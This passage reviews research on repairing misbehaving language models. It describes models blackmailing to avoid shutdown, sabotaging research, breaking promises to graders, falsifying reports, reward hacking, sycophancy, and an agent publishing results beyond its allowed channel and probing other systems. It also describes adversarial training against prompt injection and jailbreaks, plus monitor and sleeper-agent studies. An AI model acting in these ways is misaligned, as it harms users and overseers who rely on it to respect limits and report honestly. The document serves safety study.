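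Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 learned a fairly general rule. Wallace and colleagues present eight randomly chosen attacks with responses from GPT-5.6 and an older model. The attacks have different aims, including obtaining money or passwords and installing malicious software. In several cases, GPT-5.6 identifies the hostile text in its written reasoning as an injected instruction from an untrusted source, then returns to the user's task. A model that had only memorised phrases might not do this. But GPT-Red wrote all eight attacks, so they cannot show how GPT-5.6 responds to another attacker's style.

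### What human attackers and outside testers add

The human attacks are valuable because people wrote them without using GPT-Red or its training tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. Its training should have helped little against these attacks if it had learned only to recognise GPT-Red's usual methods.

There was less room for improvement, however, because human competitors had broken GPT-5.1 in only 13% of the scenarios, before OpenAI trained any released model against GPT-Red or its predecessors. Also, nobody revised the attacks after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks, still found some that worked in the same competition scenarios.

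OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows another comparison between GPT-Red's attacks and those from an independent source. OpenAI continued the same kind of adversarial training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It tested the model on GPT-Red's indirect injections, and the security company Gray Swan tested it on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the corresponding GPT-Red result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

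| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

Astra improved against both GPT-Red's and Gray Swan's attacks, but much more against GPT-Red's, which were closest to its training. The different number of attempts doesn't seem to explain this. If attempts on the same scenario are independent, an 8.5% chance that Gray Swan's attacks succeed against Astra at least once in 15 attempts requires an average success rate of at least about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times GPT-Red's rate. Against Sol, the equivalent minimum for Gray Swan's attacks is 2.1%, below GPT-Red's 3.77%.

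One would expect this pattern if part of Astra's improvement were specific to GPT-Red. It could also arise because the two tests use different scenarios and graders, or because the last few successful attacks in Gray Swan's collection exploit a weakness that GPT-Red's tasks do not cover. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by having GPT-Red attack Gray Swan's scenarios and comparing its success with that of the original attacks.

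In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the conversational tests used attackers quite different from those in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both. Testing with new attackers is more informative than holding out GPT-Red's strongest attacks, because a new attacker may have strategies that GPT-Red lacks.

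Some gains did not appear in every version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, tested with as little reasoning as users can select. They did about as well as their predecessors on conversational jailbreaks and known prompt injections. The injection tests may have been too easy to show a gain, since OpenAI retired them a month later because recent models had nearly perfect scores. The jailbreak result is harder to dismiss, although OpenAI calls it directional. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks. The tests in its paper also used a high level of reasoning, so GPT-5.6's resistance may depend partly on how much it reasons.

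### Attackers that adapt after the repair

A defence can look strong because its developer tested it on attacks written before it existed. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, found that defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections failed against stronger attacks adapted to them. Wallace and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to train an attacker instead of relying on a fixed collection of attacks.

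In the tests of GPT-5.6, though, the defender was trained last. GPT-Red finished training against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still revise an attack after seeing GPT-5.6's response, but it could not learn from thousands of attempts, as it had with the earlier models. In the smaller trial, attackers from late in training were better than early ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender. The rate of under 4% therefore measures resistance to a strong attacker that has stopped learning, and a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often.

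Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured how much difference this makes on a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They collected prompts that produced unsafe answers, trained the model to refuse them, and attacked it again. In one series of repairs, they kept the attacker the same. In the other, they retrained it after each repair, using its successes and failures against the repaired model.

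| Rounds of repair | Success of the fixed attacker | Success of the retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.4% |

After two rounds, the fixed attacker's success had fallen by about a third and the retrained attacker's by about a fifth. The retrained attacker still succeeded nearly twice as often as the fixed one had before any repair. It also found failures on about as many topics as at the start, an average of 306 per sample compared with 321, while the fixed attacker's range shrank from 196 topics to 165. A developer who tested the model only with the fixed attacker would have thought the model was running out of weaknesses.

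The repair may have done even less than these rates suggest. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as successful only if the model gave an unsafe answer all five times they tried it. A prompt that works 90% of the time passes that test 59% of the time, and one that works 80% of the time passes it only 33% of the time. A small improvement in the model's behaviour can therefore nearly halve the measured success rate. (Their repair was also much simpler than OpenAI's, so it is a poor guide to how well GPT-5.6 would withstand a retrained attacker.)

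Attackers can also overfit. Hu and colleagues trained an attacker on nine categories of unsafe content and tested it on those and others. Training made it two to four times as successful on both groups, but its success on the unfamiliar categories began to fall when it was trained on more than about 3,000 examples per category. If such an attacker generates all of a developer's training data, the developer's model will have the same blind spots.

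A trained attacker that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers trained directly against a hardened model often found no failures, although another training method showed that failures existed. As a defender improves, nearly every attempt gets the same zero reward, so the reward doesn't show which attempts came close.

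OpenAI's own search is still finding new attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, and that could spread from one agent to another. OpenAI had seen this only in simulations and plans to train future models against it. The company hopes that each more robust model will give the next attacker a harder target to train against.

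Earlier work had tried parts of this approach. Wallace and colleagues group Google's 2025 report on defending Gemini against indirect injections with studies that used a prompted attacker or trained one on narrow goals in a few settings. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) had trained language models by self-play. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red's main advance on that work is its scale and its range of tasks and goals.

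### Wrongful refusals and lost capability

A model can resist every injection by ignoring everything it reads, and every jailbreak by refusing every request. OpenAI makes the same point and says it tested GPT-5.6 for general ability and for refusals of legitimate requests. It found ordinary capabilities unaffected, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives the figures. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and handles harmful ones more safely. These results are reassuring about the whole training process, but they don't isolate the effect of training on the attacks.

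The reward for prompt injections encourages the defender to stay useful, since the defender must finish the original task as well as resist the attack. The jailbreak reward gives less protection against needless refusals. The defender scores well if its answer is far from the most harmful one possible, and a refusal always achieves that, so OpenAI has to rely on other training tasks to penalize refusals. Hu and colleagues' comparison of repair rounds has the same problem, since it tracks attack success and variety but not how often the repaired model refused harmless requests.

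Differences in capability also make models harder to compare. Among the three versions of GPT-5.6, attacks through tools and documents succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, a smaller model than Sol. Luna may be better at ignoring hostile instructions, or it may sometimes be unable to carry them out. Reporting how often each model completed the user's task under attack would help distinguish these explanations.

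Training a model to resist injected instructions can also make it ignore instructions it should follow. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps in its manual, and those steps arrive through the same channel as an injection. Suppose an agent reads a million documents with legitimate instructions and ten with attacks. Training that cuts the attack success rate from 50% to zero stops about five attacks from succeeding. If it also makes the agent ignore one legitimate instruction in a thousand, 1,000 tasks go wrong. Five stolen passwords could easily be worse than 1,000 failed installations, but a developer needs both numbers to decide whether the training is worthwhile. A good test would put a harmless instruction that the user wants followed in the same place as each attack, and count how often the repaired model ignores it.

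## Experiments on removing misaligned behaviour from language models

A model can resist an attacker's prompt injection by learning to recognise instructions that don't come from the user, but a model that blackmails an engineer to avoid shutdown may not have received any hostile instructions. The developer has to change what the model does when it could gain by misbehaving, and such opportunities can arise in almost any task. Anthropic researchers made the closest comparison of direct repair with independent revision by trying both on one model and scoring them with the same tests.

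### Training on scenes like the test

Kutasov and colleagues ran their main comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, using three honeypots that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had finished pretraining Sonnet 4 (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text) before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about that test. On average, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

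For the direct repair, they used scenes like the honeypots, which gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected the model's responses, used another model to discard every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved, and trained the model on about 10,000 of the rest. In all of these, the assistant passed up an opportunity much like the ones in the test, yet the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

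They then kept the scenes and changed the responses. While generating transcripts, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to admit uncertainty about the right course and to work openly within established rules. In the new transcripts, the assistant tended to discuss its values and the ethics of the choice instead of simply ignoring the opportunity. Training on these transcripts, with the extra instructions removed, cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

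The first set of transcripts may have taught the model little new behaviour. Sonnet 4 behaved well in 78% of test runs before any repair, and the filter kept its ordinary good responses. A transcript in which the assistant never mentions the compromising emails shows how to behave after overlooking an opportunity, but not after noticing one and starting to consider it.

### Training on advice to users

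For the independent revision, the researchers used conversations in which a user asks the assistant for advice and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants to relax a rule that requires human approval before automatic defences can affect more than 10% of the network. The assistant discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval, but declines to name a new threshold because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. Nobody threatens to replace the assistant, and its only role is to give advice.

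Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenes.

| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Honeypot-like scenes with ordinary good responses, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypot-like scenes with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypot-like scenes with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
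| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The last two rows are ablations, in which the researchers left out one step of their procedure to measure its effect. Most of the benefit disappeared when they skipped the final step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to match that part better. Skipping the revision of the users' questions made no clear difference.

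On the honeypots, the quality of the responses mattered much more than the subject of the scenes. Both kinds of data reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 1% when the responses were carefully written, but left it at 15% or more when they were poorer, so moving the scenes away from the test was not enough. The subject did affect how much data the repair needed and, according to a separate audit, how far the improvement spread.

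Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the advice, so no stronger model supplied the judgement. It could already produce the better response when given the constitution and asked for a revision. The training seems to have changed what the model does by default, which may be why so little data was enough.

In both kinds of data, the ethical reasoning appeared in the user-facing response, and the hidden chain of thought was switched off. This matters to developers who want to keep the chain of thought as a separate check.

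The 1% figure probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The researchers used these honeypots to compare many versions of their data and help choose the best one, so the honeypots were no longer fully held out. The advice was also based on a short description of the fault, that the model would take extreme action to advance its interests, so the failure guided the new data even though no honeypot appeared in it. Neither point could explain much of the fall from 22%, but both are reasons to give more weight to tests that looked nothing like the honeypots.

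### Why a low honeypot score can mislead

Anthropic tested the models on an older version of its automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either amount of honeypot-like data. Because of this result, Kutasov and colleagues call it risky to train on data that closely resembles a test.

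Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of honeypot scenes and 22% of all other tempting situations. If training cuts the first rate to 1% but leaves the second unchanged, the model is still almost as dangerous, but the developer has lost the warning. In the odds formula, a model that still has the general fault now passes the honeypot test about as often as one that doesn't.

Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on honeypot-like scenes. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two models differ in many other ways.

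The researchers' exception for narrow faults, such as a single jailbreak, is consistent with this. If a particular wording gets round a model's safety training, the developer mainly wants that wording to stop working. The researchers saw blackmail, however, as a sign of a broader failure.

Most of this evidence comes from one developer's models and its own audit, which covers a finite set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested small and medium-sized models, and that other companies may get different results from the same methods. The comparison of training data on the honeypots used only Sonnet 4.

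### Finding the cause of the blackmail

Independent revision depends on correctly diagnosing what caused the misbehaviour. Anthropic considered whether its safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether training in other abilities had encouraged it, and whether the safety training had failed to cover situations like those in the honeypot tests. The researchers now favour the last explanation, because Claude 4's safety training was nearly all plain chat, while the honeypots involved acting through tools such as email.

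Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of their alignment training on a smaller Claude model to test whether the training was causing the misbehaviour or failing to remove it. Misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early, which suggests the latter. In another test, they changed the AI's name in a research-sabotage scene, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was not called Claude.

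They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs in such stories often do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites related evidence that language models resist further training and return to tendencies from pretraining.

If that is right, different stories should change the behaviour. The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with the constitution, and then taught it to hold ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

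A larger set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with much less safety training. The rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to 350 million tokens. They don't know which feature of the stories matters. Many of the later stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in hard conversations, but any story about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

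They also tested the missing-tools explanation more directly by adding varied system prompts and unneeded tool definitions to existing safety exercises. With these additions, scores on the honeypots improved faster during training. The effect was small, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned to apply its safety training mainly in plain chat.

### Why the same examples can teach different lessons

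A transcript in which an assistant declines to blackmail someone is consistent with many rules. A model trained on it might learn not to harm people to get its way, or only not to use compromising emails when someone plans to replace it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this ambiguity by training two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents gave the reason as a liking for affordable things, and the second's as a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

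The researchers then used the method against the kind of misbehaviour that Anthropic had found in Claude. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, first on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement, and then on ordinary conversations that followed those principles.

| Model | Misbehaviour before | After conversations with written reasoning | After documents and conversations |
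|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The conversations were very different from the tests, so this is further evidence that a repair can work in situations unlike its training data. However, when trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B eventually did about as well without the documents. The documents may be useful partly because they reduce the number of examples a developer needs.

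Outside researchers have found the effect fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models act as dispatchers who choose one of five ships for a trading run. Documents taught the models to follow a charter even when that cost more money. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable ship was also the one the charter required. On new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first, the figure fell to 13%.

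The 164 examples, 2% of those used at that stage, outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The other 98% fitted both motives, so only these 164 had any bearing on which one the model should act on. A company's training data could easily contain a similar share of tasks that reward the wrong thing. In conversation, the two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer could not have discovered the change by asking them about it.

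Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model follows rules that were described in its training documents but never demonstrated. The final training stage demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement is real, but a developer could not rely on compliance at these rates. The models had much less training than a commercial one, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial models.

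### When later training rewards the fault

A repair also has to last through any later training. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, and the versions that were better aligned at the start were still better aligned at the end. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so nothing in it worked against the repair.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a constitution with rules against causing harm and cheating on tests. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without the constitution, the share of these requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models that had learned the constitution reached 60% at that point and caught up by step 120. Of their harmful answers, 92% came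 after reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without the constitution.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The constitution did not prevent the cheating either, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of it on one of the two coding tests. But on written tasks unlike the coding exercises, the models with the constitution cheated about half as often as the model without it. Much of what they had learned survived outside the rewarded behaviour.

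Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave reasons for their rules with one that gave none, and found little difference. This seems to conflict with the Claude results, but the reasons they tested were weak. One constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which is a poor explanation of why harming people is wrong. The only reason given in another was that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. Li and colleagues found that fuller explanations reduced how often one model reinterpreted its own rules to justify harm, from 20% to 2%.

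OpenAI's results also differ between methods. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvement spread to subjects outside the training data and persisted under adversarial pressure. But Khursheed and colleagues cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as evidence that some benefits of training on documents fade when a model later learns other abilities. It is unwise to assume a repair has lasted without testing the finished model again.

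### Repairs that work only in some contexts

In the earlier paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to *Conditional misalignment*, this behaviour could survive safety training, including supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the experiment did not show that such behaviour arises by accident.

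In November 2025, Anthropic found an accidental case in models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored and had become misaligned more generally (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). According to *Conditional misalignment*, safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. The Claude 4 models had a similar gap between the two kinds of test.

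The cue can be much less obvious than the presence of tools. *Conditional misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model trained on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. Asked what to do when bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the question mentioned a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7% of the time. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing.

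Mixing good data with bad data was better at hiding misaligned behaviour than at removing it. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 25% with an instruction that resembled the coding data. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of only 0.41% with the same instruction.

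Developers can also change the training that produces the fault. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, so that learning it is less likely to make the model generally misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun using it for Claude. The method is closer to independent revision than to direct repair, because it changes how the model is trained instead of training on the misaligned answers.

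Training a model on bad behaviour under an instruction that asks for it can also turn that instruction into a cue for misalignment. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers with an instruction to give them. When tested with the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. These experiments used supervised training on fixed examples, so the problem may be smaller with the reinforcement learning that Anthropic used.

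### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training a model against a failure requires a grader, and the model may learn to predict what the grader will reward instead of learning the behaviour the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect with ordinary tests. For example, if the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one both tell the truth.

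The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. A capable model may recognise a prompt stating these preferences as a test, so the researchers put them in the training data, although prompting would have been simpler.

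Researchers applied the method to two versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
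|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

Honesty and task completion are both things a developer might want, so the researchers also used preferences that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. For a style $f$, they measured

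$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the alternative}),$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses $f$, and a rival authority always prefers the opposite of what the grader does. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued. When the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little.

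A check of the method used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model that Redwood had independently judged to have absorbed the cheating more deeply, and from 2 to 15 in the other. However, the trend during training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tests were short programming tasks.

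If a developer catches a reward-seeking model breaking a promise and trains it to keep promises, the model may learn only that graders reward promise-keeping in similar scenarios. Training on more varied scenarios would not necessarily help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each one earns full reward and is never penalised. Højmark and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not shown that it limits any particular repair.

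Early support for repairing models comes from anti-scheming training, which Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI described in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The method trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Højmark and colleagues report that the improvement generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Khursheed and colleagues report that the improvement weakened only slightly when the model was later trained on other abilities. These findings are compatible because a repair can persist through further training even if it applies only to a narrow range of situations.

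### Faults that direct training fixes and faults it suppresses

Direct training is most likely to fix a fault when the feature that marks the failure in training also marks it in use. Every fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so a model that learns to distrust such text has learned roughly the right rule, which may be part of why GPT-5.6 resisted these attacks so well. A model that learns to behave well when an executive plans to replace it has learned a correct but much too specific rule, because the same tendency to misbehave can appear as sabotage or false accusations in scenarios that don't involve an executive or a replacement.

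The right repair also depends on the source of the fault. If the safety training left a gap, new examples can fill it, and the Claude experiments suggest that examples with good explanations fill more of it. If another part of training rewards the fault, the developer has to correct that reward, or the two kinds of training will work against each other. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

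A developer can check how a failed test differs from the training data before choosing a repair. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, argues that calling a test familiar or unfamiliar is too crude, because how it differs from training also matters. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four but fail on one with two. Each test of the misaligned models differed from the training data in its own way. Anthropic's audit changed the kind of misbehaviour, the agentic tests added tools, and the fishing question changed one or two words. Passing one of these tests would be little evidence that a model would pass the others.

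A developer could vary one feature of a failing scene at a time. If the failure disappears when an incidental detail changes, it is probably narrow, and direct training is reasonable. If it persists when the characters, the tools and the type of harm change, training on the original scene will probably suppress only part of it. Reward-seeking is harder to expose this way because it depends on what the model believes about its grader, and that belief may stay the same in every scene. Højmark and colleagues' method can change that belief, but they warn that a negative result on a new model might mean only that the model did not believe the invented documents.

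## What developers' records show

Developers' accounts cover full-sized models in real use, which few controlled experiments do. But no company has reported running an unrepaired copy of its model alongside the repaired one as a control, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the repair.

### Reverting GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to release the update based on the trial.

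A rollback rejects an update without developers having to train new models until one passes. It restores an older model that people have already used for some time, and that use is better evidence about the model than a test score. However, a rollback needs an acceptable older model and discards everything the update improved.

OpenAI suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together caused the fault. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report adding the changes back one at a time or retraining the model without that reward, so its diagnosis is plausible but untested.

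The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because such trials partly measure thumbs ratings, which the update had started to reward. A model that had learned to please raters should do well in them, so a good result was little evidence against sycophancy and may even have been evidence for it. The expert testers' unease, which came from outside the reward system, was a better indication of the problem.

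### Tracing goblins to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) diagnoses a minor fault, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality wrote 2.5% of responses but accounted for 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

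Engineers then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers without the prompt, and that reusing the model's own answers as training data could spread it further.

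OpenAI removed the reward, which is independent revision. It also filtered creature words out of the training data, which is closer to treating the symptom. Because filtering alone could lower the goblin count, a drop in that count is a weaker test of the diagnosis. A better test would be whether other habits that the same reward encouraged, but that were not on the filter list, also declined. The investigation had already found other creature words, such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

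OpenAI published its account too early to report the result. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had earlier mentioned goblins less because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, not because it retrained the model. A model trained entirely without the reward would test the diagnosis properly.

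This fault was also unusually easy to measure, because anyone can search millions of answers for a word. No comparable search can detect an agent exceeding its instructions.

### Pausing a long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described a more serious failure in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took actions that its instructions or safeguards prohibited. It was told to share results only on the company's Slack, but it also published them in a public code repository. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. Existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. Earlier models had usually stopped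 when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

OpenAI paused access and changed several things before restoring it on a limited basis.

- It built new adversarial tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, after finding that its models were worse at this.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it.
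- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

The memory training looks like independent revision, since it addresses a suspected cause. OpenAI doesn't say how closely the training tasks resembled the incidents, so some of the training may have been direct repair.

OpenAI says that improvement on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in use. If so, that would be valuable evidence that a repair can also fix failures nobody has found, but OpenAI gives no figures for the tests or for behaviour in use. It reports only that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions and the earlier failure rate, and OpenAI reports neither.

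Even a long record without serious incidents would not show which change was responsible. The monitor can stop a task before it does harm, and users who know about the incidents may supervise the model more closely. Either would reduce serious incidents even if the model's tendencies had not changed.

OpenAI also replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of those, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which some employers would consider more severe. The replay mainly tests the safeguards, using failures that had helped to shape them. It also shows that the replayed model, whichever version it was, still attempted misaligned actions. A better test of the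 retraining would run the old and new versions on fresh tasks under the same monitor and count how often each *attempted* something forbidden.

Four months earlier, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya had warned about this use of incidents. They point out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in use into tests and then work to improve the scores. This could favour models that misbehave only when they believe nobody is watching, because uncaught failures never become tests. They say OpenAI has become "significantly more cautious about overfitting" to tests drawn from real use, though it still thinks such tests are worth running.

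### Fresh tests from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method for getting tests that do not depend on earlier failures. The method could be used, for example, to test GPT-5.4 before its release.

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and remove identifying details.
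2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grader count the known kinds.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the method, which uses fresh random tests, with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of old counterexamples (real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved).

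Thirteen types of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them. The old counterexamples did so for seven, about as many as guessing would. The sample is small and covers disallowed content in chats, not long-running agents. Still, it is a reason to doubt that scores on tests built from past incidents track behaviour in use unless a developer has checked.

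The simulation did less well against an even simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate for GPT-5.4, but the result did not support it. Many rates had barely changed, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. Among the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error for eight.

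The simulation's worst error involved "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main problem was that the simulated environment, including the tools the model could use, did not match the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

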